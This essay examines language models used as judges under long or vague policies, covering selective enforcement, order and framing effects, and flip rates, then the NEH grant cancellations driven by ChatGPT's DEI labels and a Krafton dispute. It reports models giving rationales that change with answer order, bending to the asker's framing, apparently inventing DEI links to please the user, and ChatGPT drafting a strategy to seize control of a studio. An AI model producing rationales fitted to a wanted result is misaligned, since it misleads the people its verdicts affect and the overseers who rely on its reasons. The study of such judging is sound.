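# Language models as judges under long codes of conduct, and the risk of reasons chosen to fit the result

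## Why a long code of conduct lets the judge choose the result

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do work that compliance officers, content moderators and grant reviewers used to do. Someone gives the model a written policy and an account of what a person did, posted or proposed, and asks whether the policy forbids it. A model in this role is an LLM adjudicator, whether its answer is final or only a recommendation to a human. The cases include staff conduct, social media posts and the humanities grants that ChatGPT marked as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). They share a problem that lawyers described long before computers. If a policy has enough rules, or loose enough ones, nearly everybody breaks some part of it, so whoever runs the process can choose the result first and then find a rule to support it.

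### The parts of an automated verdict

The model receives the policy, the facts and a question, and returns a verdict and a rationale. The rationale is the written reason for the verdict, and usually names a rule and the facts that breach it. Many operators use an approach called policy-as-prompt, in which they put the text of the policy into the model's instructions and do no training for the task. Older moderation systems learned instead from posts that people had labelled by hand.

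Researchers who study LLM judges, models that grade the answers of other models, describe the task in nearly the same way. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q is a question and R is the response to judge. In a conduct case, the policy is added to the instruction and the facts replace the response. Many of the measurements of bias in automated judging come from this research on grading answers, so they are a reason to worry about bias in conduct cases but not an estimate of it.

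Suppose a logistics company has a forty-page code of conduct, and Dana, a dispatcher, writes in the team channel: "Third rota change this week. Does anybody upstairs read these before sending them?" Her manager pastes the code and the message into a chatbot. If he asks whether the message breaches the code, the model may well answer that it does not, because the code protects good-faith comment on working conditions. If he asks which provisions the message breaches, the model may answer that it breaches section 4.2, on respectful communication, because the message implies in front of colleagues that managers are careless. Both answers quote the code correctly and read well.

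Suppose the manager wanted Dana gone because she had telephoned the safety inspectorate. Choosing that result and then finding section 4.2 to support it is selective justification. The stated reason is also a pretext, because it hides the real one, even if Dana did break section 4.2. An unfaithful explanation is a different fault, in which the model's rationale omits or misstates what caused its verdict. If the wording of the manager's question tipped the model towards "breach" and the rationale mentions only section 4.2, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the manager had no bad motive.

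### An old complaint about prosecutors

In *The Federal Prosecutor*, a speech to chief federal prosecutors, US Attorney General Robert Jackson (1940) said that even with ten times its staff, the Justice Department could not make a pretence of reaching every probable violation of federal law. Police who strictly enforced the traffic laws, he said, would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, which lets them choose their defendants. The law books contain so many crimes that a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone. The job then becomes "picking the man and then searching the law books", and Jackson thought the people most at risk were those whose politics or manner annoyed whoever was in power.

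Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch put the point more bluntly in his partial dissent in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), writing that criminal laws now cover so much once-innocent conduct that "almost anyone can be arrested for something". If so, a genuine offence is little evidence of why the police picked a particular person. Russell Bartlett had sued the state troopers who arrested him at a festival in Alaska, alleging that they did it because of what he had said to them. They answered that they had probable cause, meaning adequate grounds to think he had committed a crime. The majority ruled against Bartlett but accepted a narrow version of the same point. Its example was officers arresting a vocal critic of the police for jaywalking at a junction where everybody jaywalks and arrests are rare.

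Gorsuch and Janie Nitze later wrote a book, *Over Ruled*, about the scale of the problem. Reason's *Neil Gorsuch Says There Are Too Many Laws* repeats the book's figures: some scholars count more than 5,000 federal crimes in statutes, and an estimated 300,000 or more are in federal agencies' rules.

Private codes are also long, though no employer has one of that size, and losing a job or an account is less serious than being arrested. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' moderation policies and found 3,014 for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. They divided the Bluesky policy, the shortest, into 177 rules.

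### The arithmetic of many rules

Let a code have n rules, and let a person break each of them with probability p over some period. The chance of keeping one rule is 1 − p. If breaches are independent, so that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance of keeping all of them is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 200 rules and a 2% chance for each, that comes to 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

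| Chance of breaking each rule | 10 rules | 50 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

The average person in the 200-rule example breaks four rules. About 91% of people break at least two, so anyone who wants a case against a particular employee can usually pick the charge that sounds worst or is hardest to rebut.

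The 98% figure relies on the strong assumption that breaches are independent. Real breaches cluster, since some people are careless about everything. Suppose half the staff break each rule with probability 0.2% and the other half with probability 3.8%. The average is still 2%, but the share of staff with at least one breach falls to about 66%, made up of a third of the careful half and practically all of the careless half. Rules also overlap. If the 200 rules form twenty groups of ten, and anyone who breaks one rule in a group breaks the other nine too, the code behaves like a code of twenty rules and the share is 33%. If the same people break every rule together, it is 2%. Rates that differ from rule to rule push the share up slightly if the average stays the same. The 98% is therefore only an illustration, but a long code can still leave most people with at least one breach, while a careful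 minority may have none.

p also depends on how far back anybody looks and how often the model makes mistakes. A monthly chance of 0.1% per rule becomes 2% over twenty months, so a search of two years of messages turns up breaches that a search of last week's would miss. A model that checks 200 rules one at a time, and wrongly finds a breach in 2% of those checks, will by the same formula accuse 98% of blameless people of breaking at least one rule.

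Models do not appear to use all of a code when nobody directs them to. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open-weight models to cite the parts of the Bluesky policy behind their verdicts on posts that the platform had already labelled, and 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules are exceptions or statements of principle that nobody could breach, and others did not apply to any of the posts. Still, an undirected model probably considers fewer rules than the document contains. A user can get a neglected rule considered by naming it in the question.

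### Vague rules do the same with fewer words

If 200 rules each fit one person in fifty, and the rules apply independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one fits a given person. Ten rules give the same chance if each fits one person in three. A rule against "unprofessional conduct" or "behaviour that damages trust" can easily fit that many people.

Jackson saw this danger too, especially in prosecutions for "subversive activities", because prosecutors had no definite standard for them, as they did for murder or larceny, and those in office tend to see subversion in anyone who wants to replace them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion in the Supreme Court's *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) lists everyday equivalents: breach of the peace, disorderly conduct, loitering, and failure to comply with an officer's instruction. She argued that such laws let police find probable cause for arrests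 they make out of spite. Gorsuch, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Vague laws invite arbitrary power*, has said that vague laws "invite the exercise of arbitrary power" because prosecutors and courts can make up what the laws require.

With a long list of precise rules, though, someone has to search for a breach, and others can check it once it is found. A short list of vague rules requires no search, but someone has to argue that a rule covers what happened, so the probability p depends on the reader as much as on the conduct.

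The length of a code is therefore a poor guide to how much it exposes people, because added text may narrow a prohibition instead of creating a new one. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the short definitions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged ordinary posts much more often than human annotators did. Adding the detailed enforcement rules, with their exceptions, roughly halved the flagging.

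### Selection and steering

A person who wants a particular result from an LLM judge can get it by choosing whom to submit (selection) or by writing the prompt so that the verdict or rationale comes out as desired (steering).

Selection needs no trick at the keyboard. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and the 98% figure holds, so that about 982 of them have broken some rule. A director submits the records of five people who signed a petition. A flawless adjudicator will most likely report five breaches, cite the right rule for each and give the same answers however anybody rewords the question. Every verdict is correct, and the outcome is still selective enforcement, the punishment of some rule-breakers while others who did the same go free. The evidence of it lies with the other 977, who are potential comparators: people alike in the relevant respects, whose treatment can be set beside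 that of the five. Gorsuch's example in *Nieves* has this structure. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) San Francisco had jailed many Chinese immigrants for running laundries without permits and had left white owners guilty of the same infraction alone. The laundrymen may well have broken a valid law. (How courts test a stated reason for pretext is a large subject of its own.)

A consistent judge does not correct for the director's choice of whom to submit, because the judge is never given the records of the people left out. Consistency may even help the director, who can call the model neutral because it treats identical records identically. Much the same is true when the director chooses which of a person's messages to submit. If the model is given one sharp remark from a year of courteous ones, it will judge that remark without the others.

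A consistent judge would prevent steering, which works only if something other than the policy and the facts can change the answer. That could be a leading question, a hint from a senior colleague, where a rule appears on the page, or repetition. By the formula given earlier, if a model returns "breach" on a borderline case one time in ten, a manager who wants that verdict and runs the case ten times has a 65% chance of getting it at least once.

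### How steering shows up in measurements

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by the order in which rules, options, parties or evidence appear. The best-studied form is position bias, where an LLM judge comparing two answers tends to favour whichever appears in a particular position.

The effect persists in recent models. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers, planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which of the two was sounder. They presented each of 1,858 pairs in both orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. For the strongest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, the corresponding figures were 86–88% and 78–79%. The researchers had removed pairs that a panel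 of models found easy, so the gaps should be smaller on ordinary material.

The rationales in that study are more troubling than the scores. In one pair, the tampered design left certain failures out of a win-rate calculation. The model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the sound design came first, but praised it as a perfect way to isolate the effect of interest when the sound design came second. Models sometimes chose wrongly even though they could recognize the flaw. Among the pairs that Opus 4.6 got right in only one order, its rationale for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

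Some judges favour an answer for its position much more than others do. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could explain. This bias can disappear on questions with one right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in the American law school admission test, and frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, without systematically favouring any position. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order agreed with the reference answer 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% for verdicts that stayed the same. Order seems to matter most when the model is unsure which answer is better, as when it applies a vague rule to an ambiguous message.

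A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question, or the role the model is told to play, changes the verdict while the facts stay the same. Dana's manager produced one by asking which provisions she had breached, which assumes that she had breached some. *FramingQA* (2026) builds such assumptions into its questions and finds that models answer inconsistently about the same fact as the assumption changes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a test of LLM judges that inspect the work of AI agents, found that a cue stating that a fault was present moved the judge far more than a cue asking it to check for the fault. The shift was largest when the claim came from a supposed domain expert. On four of five datasets, cues towards failure also overturned more correct verdicts than matching cues towards success. If that carries over to the workplace, "HR has confirmed a breach of 4.2" would bias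 the model more than "please check 4.2", and a manager who says the employee is guilty would sway it more than one who says she is innocent.

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes after a change that should not matter. For framing, *Framing Matters* (2026) defines it as the share of cases where the base prompt and the framed prompt give different decisions. The flip rate needs a baseline because harmless rewording also changes some verdicts, so *Framing Matters* compares framing with a plain paraphrase. If a hostile framing flips 30 verdicts in 200 and a paraphrase flips 12, the rates are 15% and 6%, and only the nine-point difference is evidence that the framing had an effect. Even an identical prompt can give a different answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) reran eleven judges, all now old, at the setting meant to remove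 randomness, and three of them changed 3.1–5.7% of their verdicts. The direction of the flips also matters. Thirty flips split evenly between "breach" and "no breach" look like noise, but thirty flips to "breach" would help a manager who wants that verdict.

Flip rates reflect decision consistency, which is whether the same case gets the same verdict across repeated runs, rewordings or models. Justification consistency, which Majumdar and colleagues call "judgment consistency", is whether the model judges the case under the same rules and for the same reasons. If three runs all find Dana in breach, but once for disrespect, once for posting out of hours and once for harming the company's reputation, decision consistency is perfect and justification consistency is poor. Dana cannot answer a charge that changes each time, and the pattern suggests that no single one of the three rules determines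 the verdict.

### What a model changes, for worse and for better

Human officials have always been able to pick a target and then search the law books for an offence, but the search was slow and took staff. Majumdar and colleagues paid between 17 and 63 dollars in fees to have a frontier model judge 4,000 posts, or 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post, depending on the model and the amount of policy text. An open-weight model with the full policy in its prompt judged about 49 posts a minute. The shortage of staff that Jackson described forced prosecutors to choose their cases, but it also limited how many people they could investigate for a technical offence. At these prices, that limit has largely gone.

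An official who must give a reason he does not believe may write it badly, refuse, or tell someone. But a model can write a competent justification for either result, as the two readings of the win-rate exclusion show, so a reader cannot tell from the quality of the writing how strongly the rule supports the verdict.

Language models also tend to please the person who asks. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for flattering behaviour in open-ended advice, found that every model it tested accepted the asker's framing of a situation more often than human respondents did. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes the moral form of this, in which a model takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side the user is on. Two people seeking private advice could each consult the model and each be told they were right, but in a disciplinary case only the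 manager consults it, so this tendency always works against Dana.

The low cost of running a model adjudicator could also make enforcement fairer. An employer can run every record through it under one fixed prompt before anyone names a suspect, which no human department could afford to do. The employer can also present each case in both orders, repeat it, and log every prompt and answer. Human officials cannot judge a case afresh on request because they remember their earlier decision.

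Judging every employee still leaves the firm to choose whom to punish. If 982 out of 1,000 turn out to be in breach, the firm will not dismiss them all, so it will make its selection after the verdict instead of before. Unlike before, a log would name the 977 who were in breach but went unpunished, provided that the firm submitted everyone and someone other than the director can read it.

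## The humanities grants that ChatGPT marked as DEI

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for books, archives, museum exhibits and research in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, together worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grantees sued. Their lawyers obtained the prompt an official gave to ChatGPT, the model's answers, and the lists of grants to cancel and to keep.

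On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grantees in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute over the facts that mattered.

### From executive orders to staff ratings

An application to the NEH normally goes through expert reviewers, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chair decides. Congress told the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. The agency almost never cancelled a grant it had made. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of cases in about two decades, and the ones he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

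On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that changed what the agency was looking for. In one he told agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" grants as far as the law allowed, and to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" such programmes. In the other he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs' brief, says the orders defined none of these terms. The brief is right about DEI, the eventual basis for most of the cancellations, but wrong about "gender ideology", which McMahon notes the second order did define.

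NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 "high", "medium" or "low" according to how much it promoted the listed subjects, or "N/A" if they saw no connection. Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for potential termination. So the agency was already preparing cuts before outsiders took over, but its staff knew the field and had not cancelled any grants.

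### Keywords, then a chatbot

The outsiders, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump had created under Elon Musk. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or judged a humanities project before. They first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March.

Fox first searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The "Craziest Grants" included a virtual-reality tour of two sites in the American Southwest, including Mesa Verde, guided by voices from Native American communities. Fox admitted that the labels were subjective. The plaintiffs point out in their brief that he did not search for corresponding terms such as "white" or "heterosexual".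 Fox said that he discarded the list and did not use it to choose grants, but he emailed it to himself on 3 April, the day he finished sending out the cancellations.

On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh also sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about 322 million dollars still unspent, which he presumed the government could claw back. McDonald remembered the aim as "a clean slate". If he remembered correctly, the two men had an outcome in mind before they had a reason to cancel any particular grant.

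Wolfson sent them the staff ratings the next day. Fox counted the grants that staff had flagged as DEI, including some rated only "medium" or "low". That left the N/A grants, in which staff had found nothing to object to. Fox used ChatGPT on these. He testified that he wanted to "isolate" more grants to terminate, and that he used the tool to highlight "why" a grant might relate to DEI. Someone looking for why a grant relates to DEI needs a "Yes", so they can't treat whether it does as an open question.

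Fox gave ChatGPT 1,162 short project descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet, each with the same prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and instructed the model to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", begin with "Yes." or "No." and add "a brief explanation". In the version that the American Council of Learned Societies quotes, the last sentence forbids the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how the model understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Cavanaugh said that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left.

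Fox then merged the two sets of results into a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants. Each had a "Yes" in a column headed "Yes / No DEI?" and an entry under "DEI Rationale". For a grant that staff had flagged, the entry recorded only that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the rest, Fox copied in ChatGPT's sentence unchanged. McDonald, who received the lists, testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job.

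### Four of the answers

One project aimed to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. The texts survive in damaged fragments, and the researchers planned to read them with multispectral imaging, which photographs a page under many wavelengths of light to bring out lost ink. ChatGPT marked the project as DEI in a single sentence that linked it to "Jewish thought". The project's description was almost entirely about imaging and reconstructing texts. The model appears to have picked out the one phrase that named a religious or ethnic group.

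*How the City Became Plastic* was a history of the plastics industry's campaign to make American cities rewrite their building, infrastructure and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", with effects on waste management and infrastructure. It then added "#DEI". The explanation summarizes the project accurately but gives no reason for the answer, because nothing in it except the hashtag connects plastics or city officials with diversity, equity or inclusion.

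A third project would have tested a way to digitize flap books, which have paper flaps for readers to lift, so that people could still move the flaps on a screen. The books came from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. ChatGPT wrote that the project addressed a gap in current practice and was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The model seems to have conflated including a type of book with including people, which is what inclusion means in DEI policy. When shown ChatGPT's sentence, McDonald agreed under oath that it identified no DEI component and said that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

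The last of the four was a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, through surveillance, detention camps and restrictions on language and religion. McMahon does not quote ChatGPT's explanation, but supposes that the model marked the study as DEI because it concerned the threatened erasure of an ethnic and religious group. She found the result hard to reconcile with American policy, since administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had condemned the persecution. Yet this "Yes" is easier to defend than the other three. Although the study was not a DEI programme, it was about the treatment of a minority, so it did "relate" to a subject that people discuss under the heading of DEI.

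McMahon lists other answers that are at least as strange.

| Project | ChatGPT's link to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| An edition of surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitizing Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
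| A public reading and discussion programme in Texas | It helps people "develop critical thinking" |
| A new exhibit at a whaling museum | It creates "an inclusive and impactful experience" |

The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its own description, but ChatGPT seems to have marked the other grants as DEI because they were about a culture or would benefit someone.

### How the prompt shaped the answers

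The question had three versions, used at different stages. In the executive order, Trump asked which grantees had received money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes. NEH staff rated how far a grant promoted DEI. Fox asked whether a description related "at all" to DEI, so even the weakest connection counted. A history of a massacre relates to race and a study of the Uyghurs relates to the treatment of minorities, but neither promotes DEI or advances a DEI programme. The humanities are the study of human cultures, so a model that takes "at all" literally can find some link to DEI in most of what the NEH funds. This is an extreme case of the vague rule described in the previous section.

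Without a definition, the model could also apply a different meaning of DEI to each grant. In the answers above, the term covers Jewish thought, a gap in digitization, Roman law and critical thinking. The answers share no standard that a reader could use to check them, or to tell whether a "No" on one project is consistent with a "Yes" on a similar one. A definition limited to, say, programmes that train staff in DEI or select people by group would have excluded the plastics history and the Roman laws, and probably the Uyghur study too.

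The length limit had less effect than it may seem, because ChatGPT did not keep to it. A model can hardly state a test, apply it and mention anything on the other side in 120 characters, or about twenty words. But ChatGPT's answer on the plastics history runs to more than 170 characters and still does not say what plastics had to do with DEI. It also opens with "This description", one of the phrases that Fox had banned if the plaintiffs' version of the prompt is right. The limit did keep the answers to a sentence or so, and in many of them that sentence was taken up with describing the project.

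The order of the answer may have mattered more. Fox required the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. A language model produces its text from beginning to end, so unless it had done some reasoning before it replied, it had committed itself to "Yes" by the time it wrote the first word of the explanation. All it could do then was find something in the description that would go with a "Yes". (Whether a rationale ever reports the cause of a verdict is a question for experiments.)

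### Did ChatGPT supply what Fox seemed to want?

McMahon suggested another cause. ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the two men were looking for reasons to call grants DEI, and produced them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". She wrote that this would hardly be surprising, given the known tendency of such tools to make things up, and she thought the lack of reasoning in so many answers supported this explanation.

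This is an inference from how the answers read, not a test result. Testing it would require submitting the same descriptions with neutral wording, then with a hint that the asker wants the opposite verdict, and measuring how often the verdict changes in each case.

The suggestion fits research on models accepting the asker's framing, but there are reasons for caution. The prompt doesn't mention cancellation or hint at which answer Fox preferred, unless "at all" counts as a hint. The question is also so broad that even a model with no inclination to please could have given most of these answers. And ChatGPT often answered "No". Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions, while the merged list had only 1,057 DEI grants, some of which came from the staff ratings. If every "Yes" went onto that list, ChatGPT answered "No" to at least 105 descriptions, and probably to more than 400. A model that was simply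 giving Fox what he wanted should have answered "Yes" more often. The plastics history is the best evidence for McMahon's suggestion, because even a broad reading of DEI wouldn't ordinarily cover it.

### What a "No" was worth

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that the DOGE men were "getting pressure from the top", and that McDonald should let them know if he was no longer interested in staying on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

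McDonald objected the next morning. In emails that the American Council of Learned Societies quotes, he told Fox that the projects his staff had rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He wrote that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the "DEI Rationale" itself made clear that a project had no DEI component. He was treating the rationales as reasons that could fail, and a grant should keep its funding if its rationale did. But he also wrote that the decision was DOGE's, "as you've made clear". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

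They then turned to roughly 400 grants from the Biden years that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI. Cavanaugh testified that they presumed these grants were wasteful unless a review showed that they aligned with the new administration. Wolfson also said that the two men made clear "at various points" that they were looking for any grant that did not fit the administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI.

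DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so every grant that ChatGPT marked "Yes" was cancelled, and the 40 must all have come from the grants it marked "No". If the lists are complete, ChatGPT marked about 460 grants "No", and DOGE cancelled around 420 of them, or about nine in ten.

DOGE had no DEI rationale for those 420 or so grants, so such a rationale cannot explain the decision to cancel them. The role of the DEI label is less clear for the other 1,057. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled them solely because of the label, and the testimony supports her account of what the officials were thinking when they drew up that list. But DOGE would probably have cancelled most of them a few days later even if ChatGPT had answered "No" every time, since hardly any other Biden-era grants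 survived. ChatGPT's answers strongly affected which list a grant was on but had little effect on whether it was cancelled, so McDonald would have saved very few projects even by refuting every weak rationale in the spreadsheet.

The spared grants are also hard to explain by any rule about DEI. Most were archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. McDonald and Wolfson had little room to propose others, mainly projects on the American Revolution or ones whose loss would reflect badly on the administration. DOGE kept a project on the records of the Council of Jewish Federations from 1916 to 1999, and McDonald could not say why. It cancelled a grant for Holocaust education at a Catholic university, which McDonald thought had nothing to do with DEI. If a Jewish subject was enough to disqualify the Moses manuscripts, it should have disqualified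 the federation records too. The comparison is imperfect because these projects differ in method and purpose, but nobody who testified gave a difference that explained the result.

### The reasons the grantees received

The grantees saw none of this. Fox drafted the termination letters with a DOGE lawyer and sent them from an email address outside the NEH's own system. The letters carried McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald had not added. They gave every recipient much the same reasons: the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, it "materially fails to comply" with the terms of the grant agreement, and the NEH was moving its money in a new direction to further the President's agenda. They also said that an executive order of 19 February required the NEH to drop every activity that the law did not require, though according to the plaintiffs' brief, that order did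 not mention the NEH.

The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI, the spreadsheet or ChatGPT. The charge of failing to comply is the furthest from what had happened, because DOGE had not found that any particular grantee had broken any particular term. Someone who had lost the grant for the Moses project could have sent in proof of compliance with the grant agreement, but it would have been irrelevant to the sentence about Jewish thought, which was in a file that grantees did not know existed.

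DOGE was more candid in public. On 20 May 2025 it posted on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The letters concealed this motive from the people who might have contested it. The non-compliance charge is an odd pretext, since DOGE publicised the real motive, but it fits the definition.

The rationales became public only because the plaintiffs pressed for them. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with nothing in them about keywords or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce more. The government then produced about 3,700 further documents, including the prompt and the answers.

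### The government's defence and the ruling

The First Amendment bars the government from penalizing private speech for its viewpoint. The government may choose its own message, but McMahon held that a book or exhibit made with an NEH grant is the grantee's speech. The government's lawyers argued, among other things, that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Fox had called the model's answers an "intermediary step".

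McMahon compared this to a comedian's old catchphrase about the devil making her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so she treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument and its answers as the government's own. She also looked for evidence that the step had been intermediate, but neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. This second point seems to me the stronger one, because anyone reviewing the output would surely have questioned the entry for the Boston Pops.

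Fox did not disown the answers either. He testified that one of the cancelled projects, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned "marginalized female voices".

Many of the answers were odd, but this did not affect the ruling. McMahon wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to single out grants for ideas the administration disliked, whether or not the labels were coherent. A careful definition and a better model would have kept the Roman laws and the plastics history off the DEI list, but the list would still have been unlawful.

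The government also maintained that McDonald, as head of the agency, had made the final decision, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this because McDonald had told Fox in writing that the decision was DOGE's, DOGE had overruled him, and he could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". She also held that the cancellations were unlawful because Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants.

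Her third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination between groups. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a summary of the case and its docket, reports her finding that the government had used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion and other traits with no rational link to a legitimate interest. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her as saying that DOGE "blatantly used" such traits. The brevity of ChatGPT's explanations hurt the government here. For example, ChatGPT justified the label on a biography of Oscar Adams Jr. by saying that the book explored the life of "a Black lawyer and jurist", and the sentence contained so little else that his race was the only visible reason for the label. Plaintiffs' lawyers asked Fox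 whether he had done anything to stop the model's idea of DEI from discriminating by race, and he said no. When they asked the same about sex, he said "It didn't matter."

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal before the same court over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) said that appeal was due for argument on 29 May.

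## Dismissals, chatbots and tests of workplace judgement

Justin Fox, the DOGE official, asked ChatGPT for a verdict on each grant. In two American employment disputes that judges decided in 2026, people used it at other stages. A chief executive consulted it while looking for a way out of a large payment, and an administrative assistant said she had used it to write up a dismissal that had already happened. Neither is known to have asked it whether anyone had broken a rule, so it was not an LLM adjudicator in either case. But both judges had to decide whether the employer's stated reasons were its real ones, which meant examining what ChatGPT had contributed.

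### A payment that Krafton did not want to make

Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio known for the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a part of the price that depends on how the business does after the sale. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery describes the terms in her opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, issued on 16 March 2026. Krafton owed no earnout until the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, and then owed $3.12 for every further dollar, so about $80 million of extra revenue was enough to reach the cap.

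Only revenue up to the end of 2025 counted, though the sellers could extend the period by six months. Krafton therefore stood to save money if the studio's next game came out late. To protect themselves against this, the sellers had negotiated a contract that gave operational control of the studio, including the choice of launch dates, to its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its head, Ted Gill. They kept that control as long as any one of them worked there, and Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause".

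In spring 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* on 14 August in early access, which would let players buy the unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance staff forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million if sales went very well. They estimated that the whole studio was worth about $93.5 million to Krafton. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase, but he complained that the contract was a bad deal and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

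At a review on 27 May, some Krafton executives said that the game was not ready and lacked "freshness" and "volume". But Krafton's creative director thought it better to release the game that year, and Maria Park, its head of corporate development, told Kim that the current version was not in such bad shape. Another Krafton employee, assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think that people wanted to "create excuses to not pay the earn outs".

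### What ChatGPT contributed

Kim was already considering dismissals at the start of June. On 2 June Park warned him that dismissing the three for cause would probably not get rid of the earnout, and could bring a lawsuit and bad publicity. Kim then turned to ChatGPT, but its first answer on record was not one he wanted. He told Park that it, too, was starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

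He kept consulting ChatGPT, and at its suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It advised Krafton to keep repeating that quality and the fans' trust came first, and to lock down access to the code and the right to publish on Steam, the largest online shop for the studio's PC games. The plan included legal memoranda, a log of all communications, and money to keep key staff. It also recommended mixing hard and soft approaches so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

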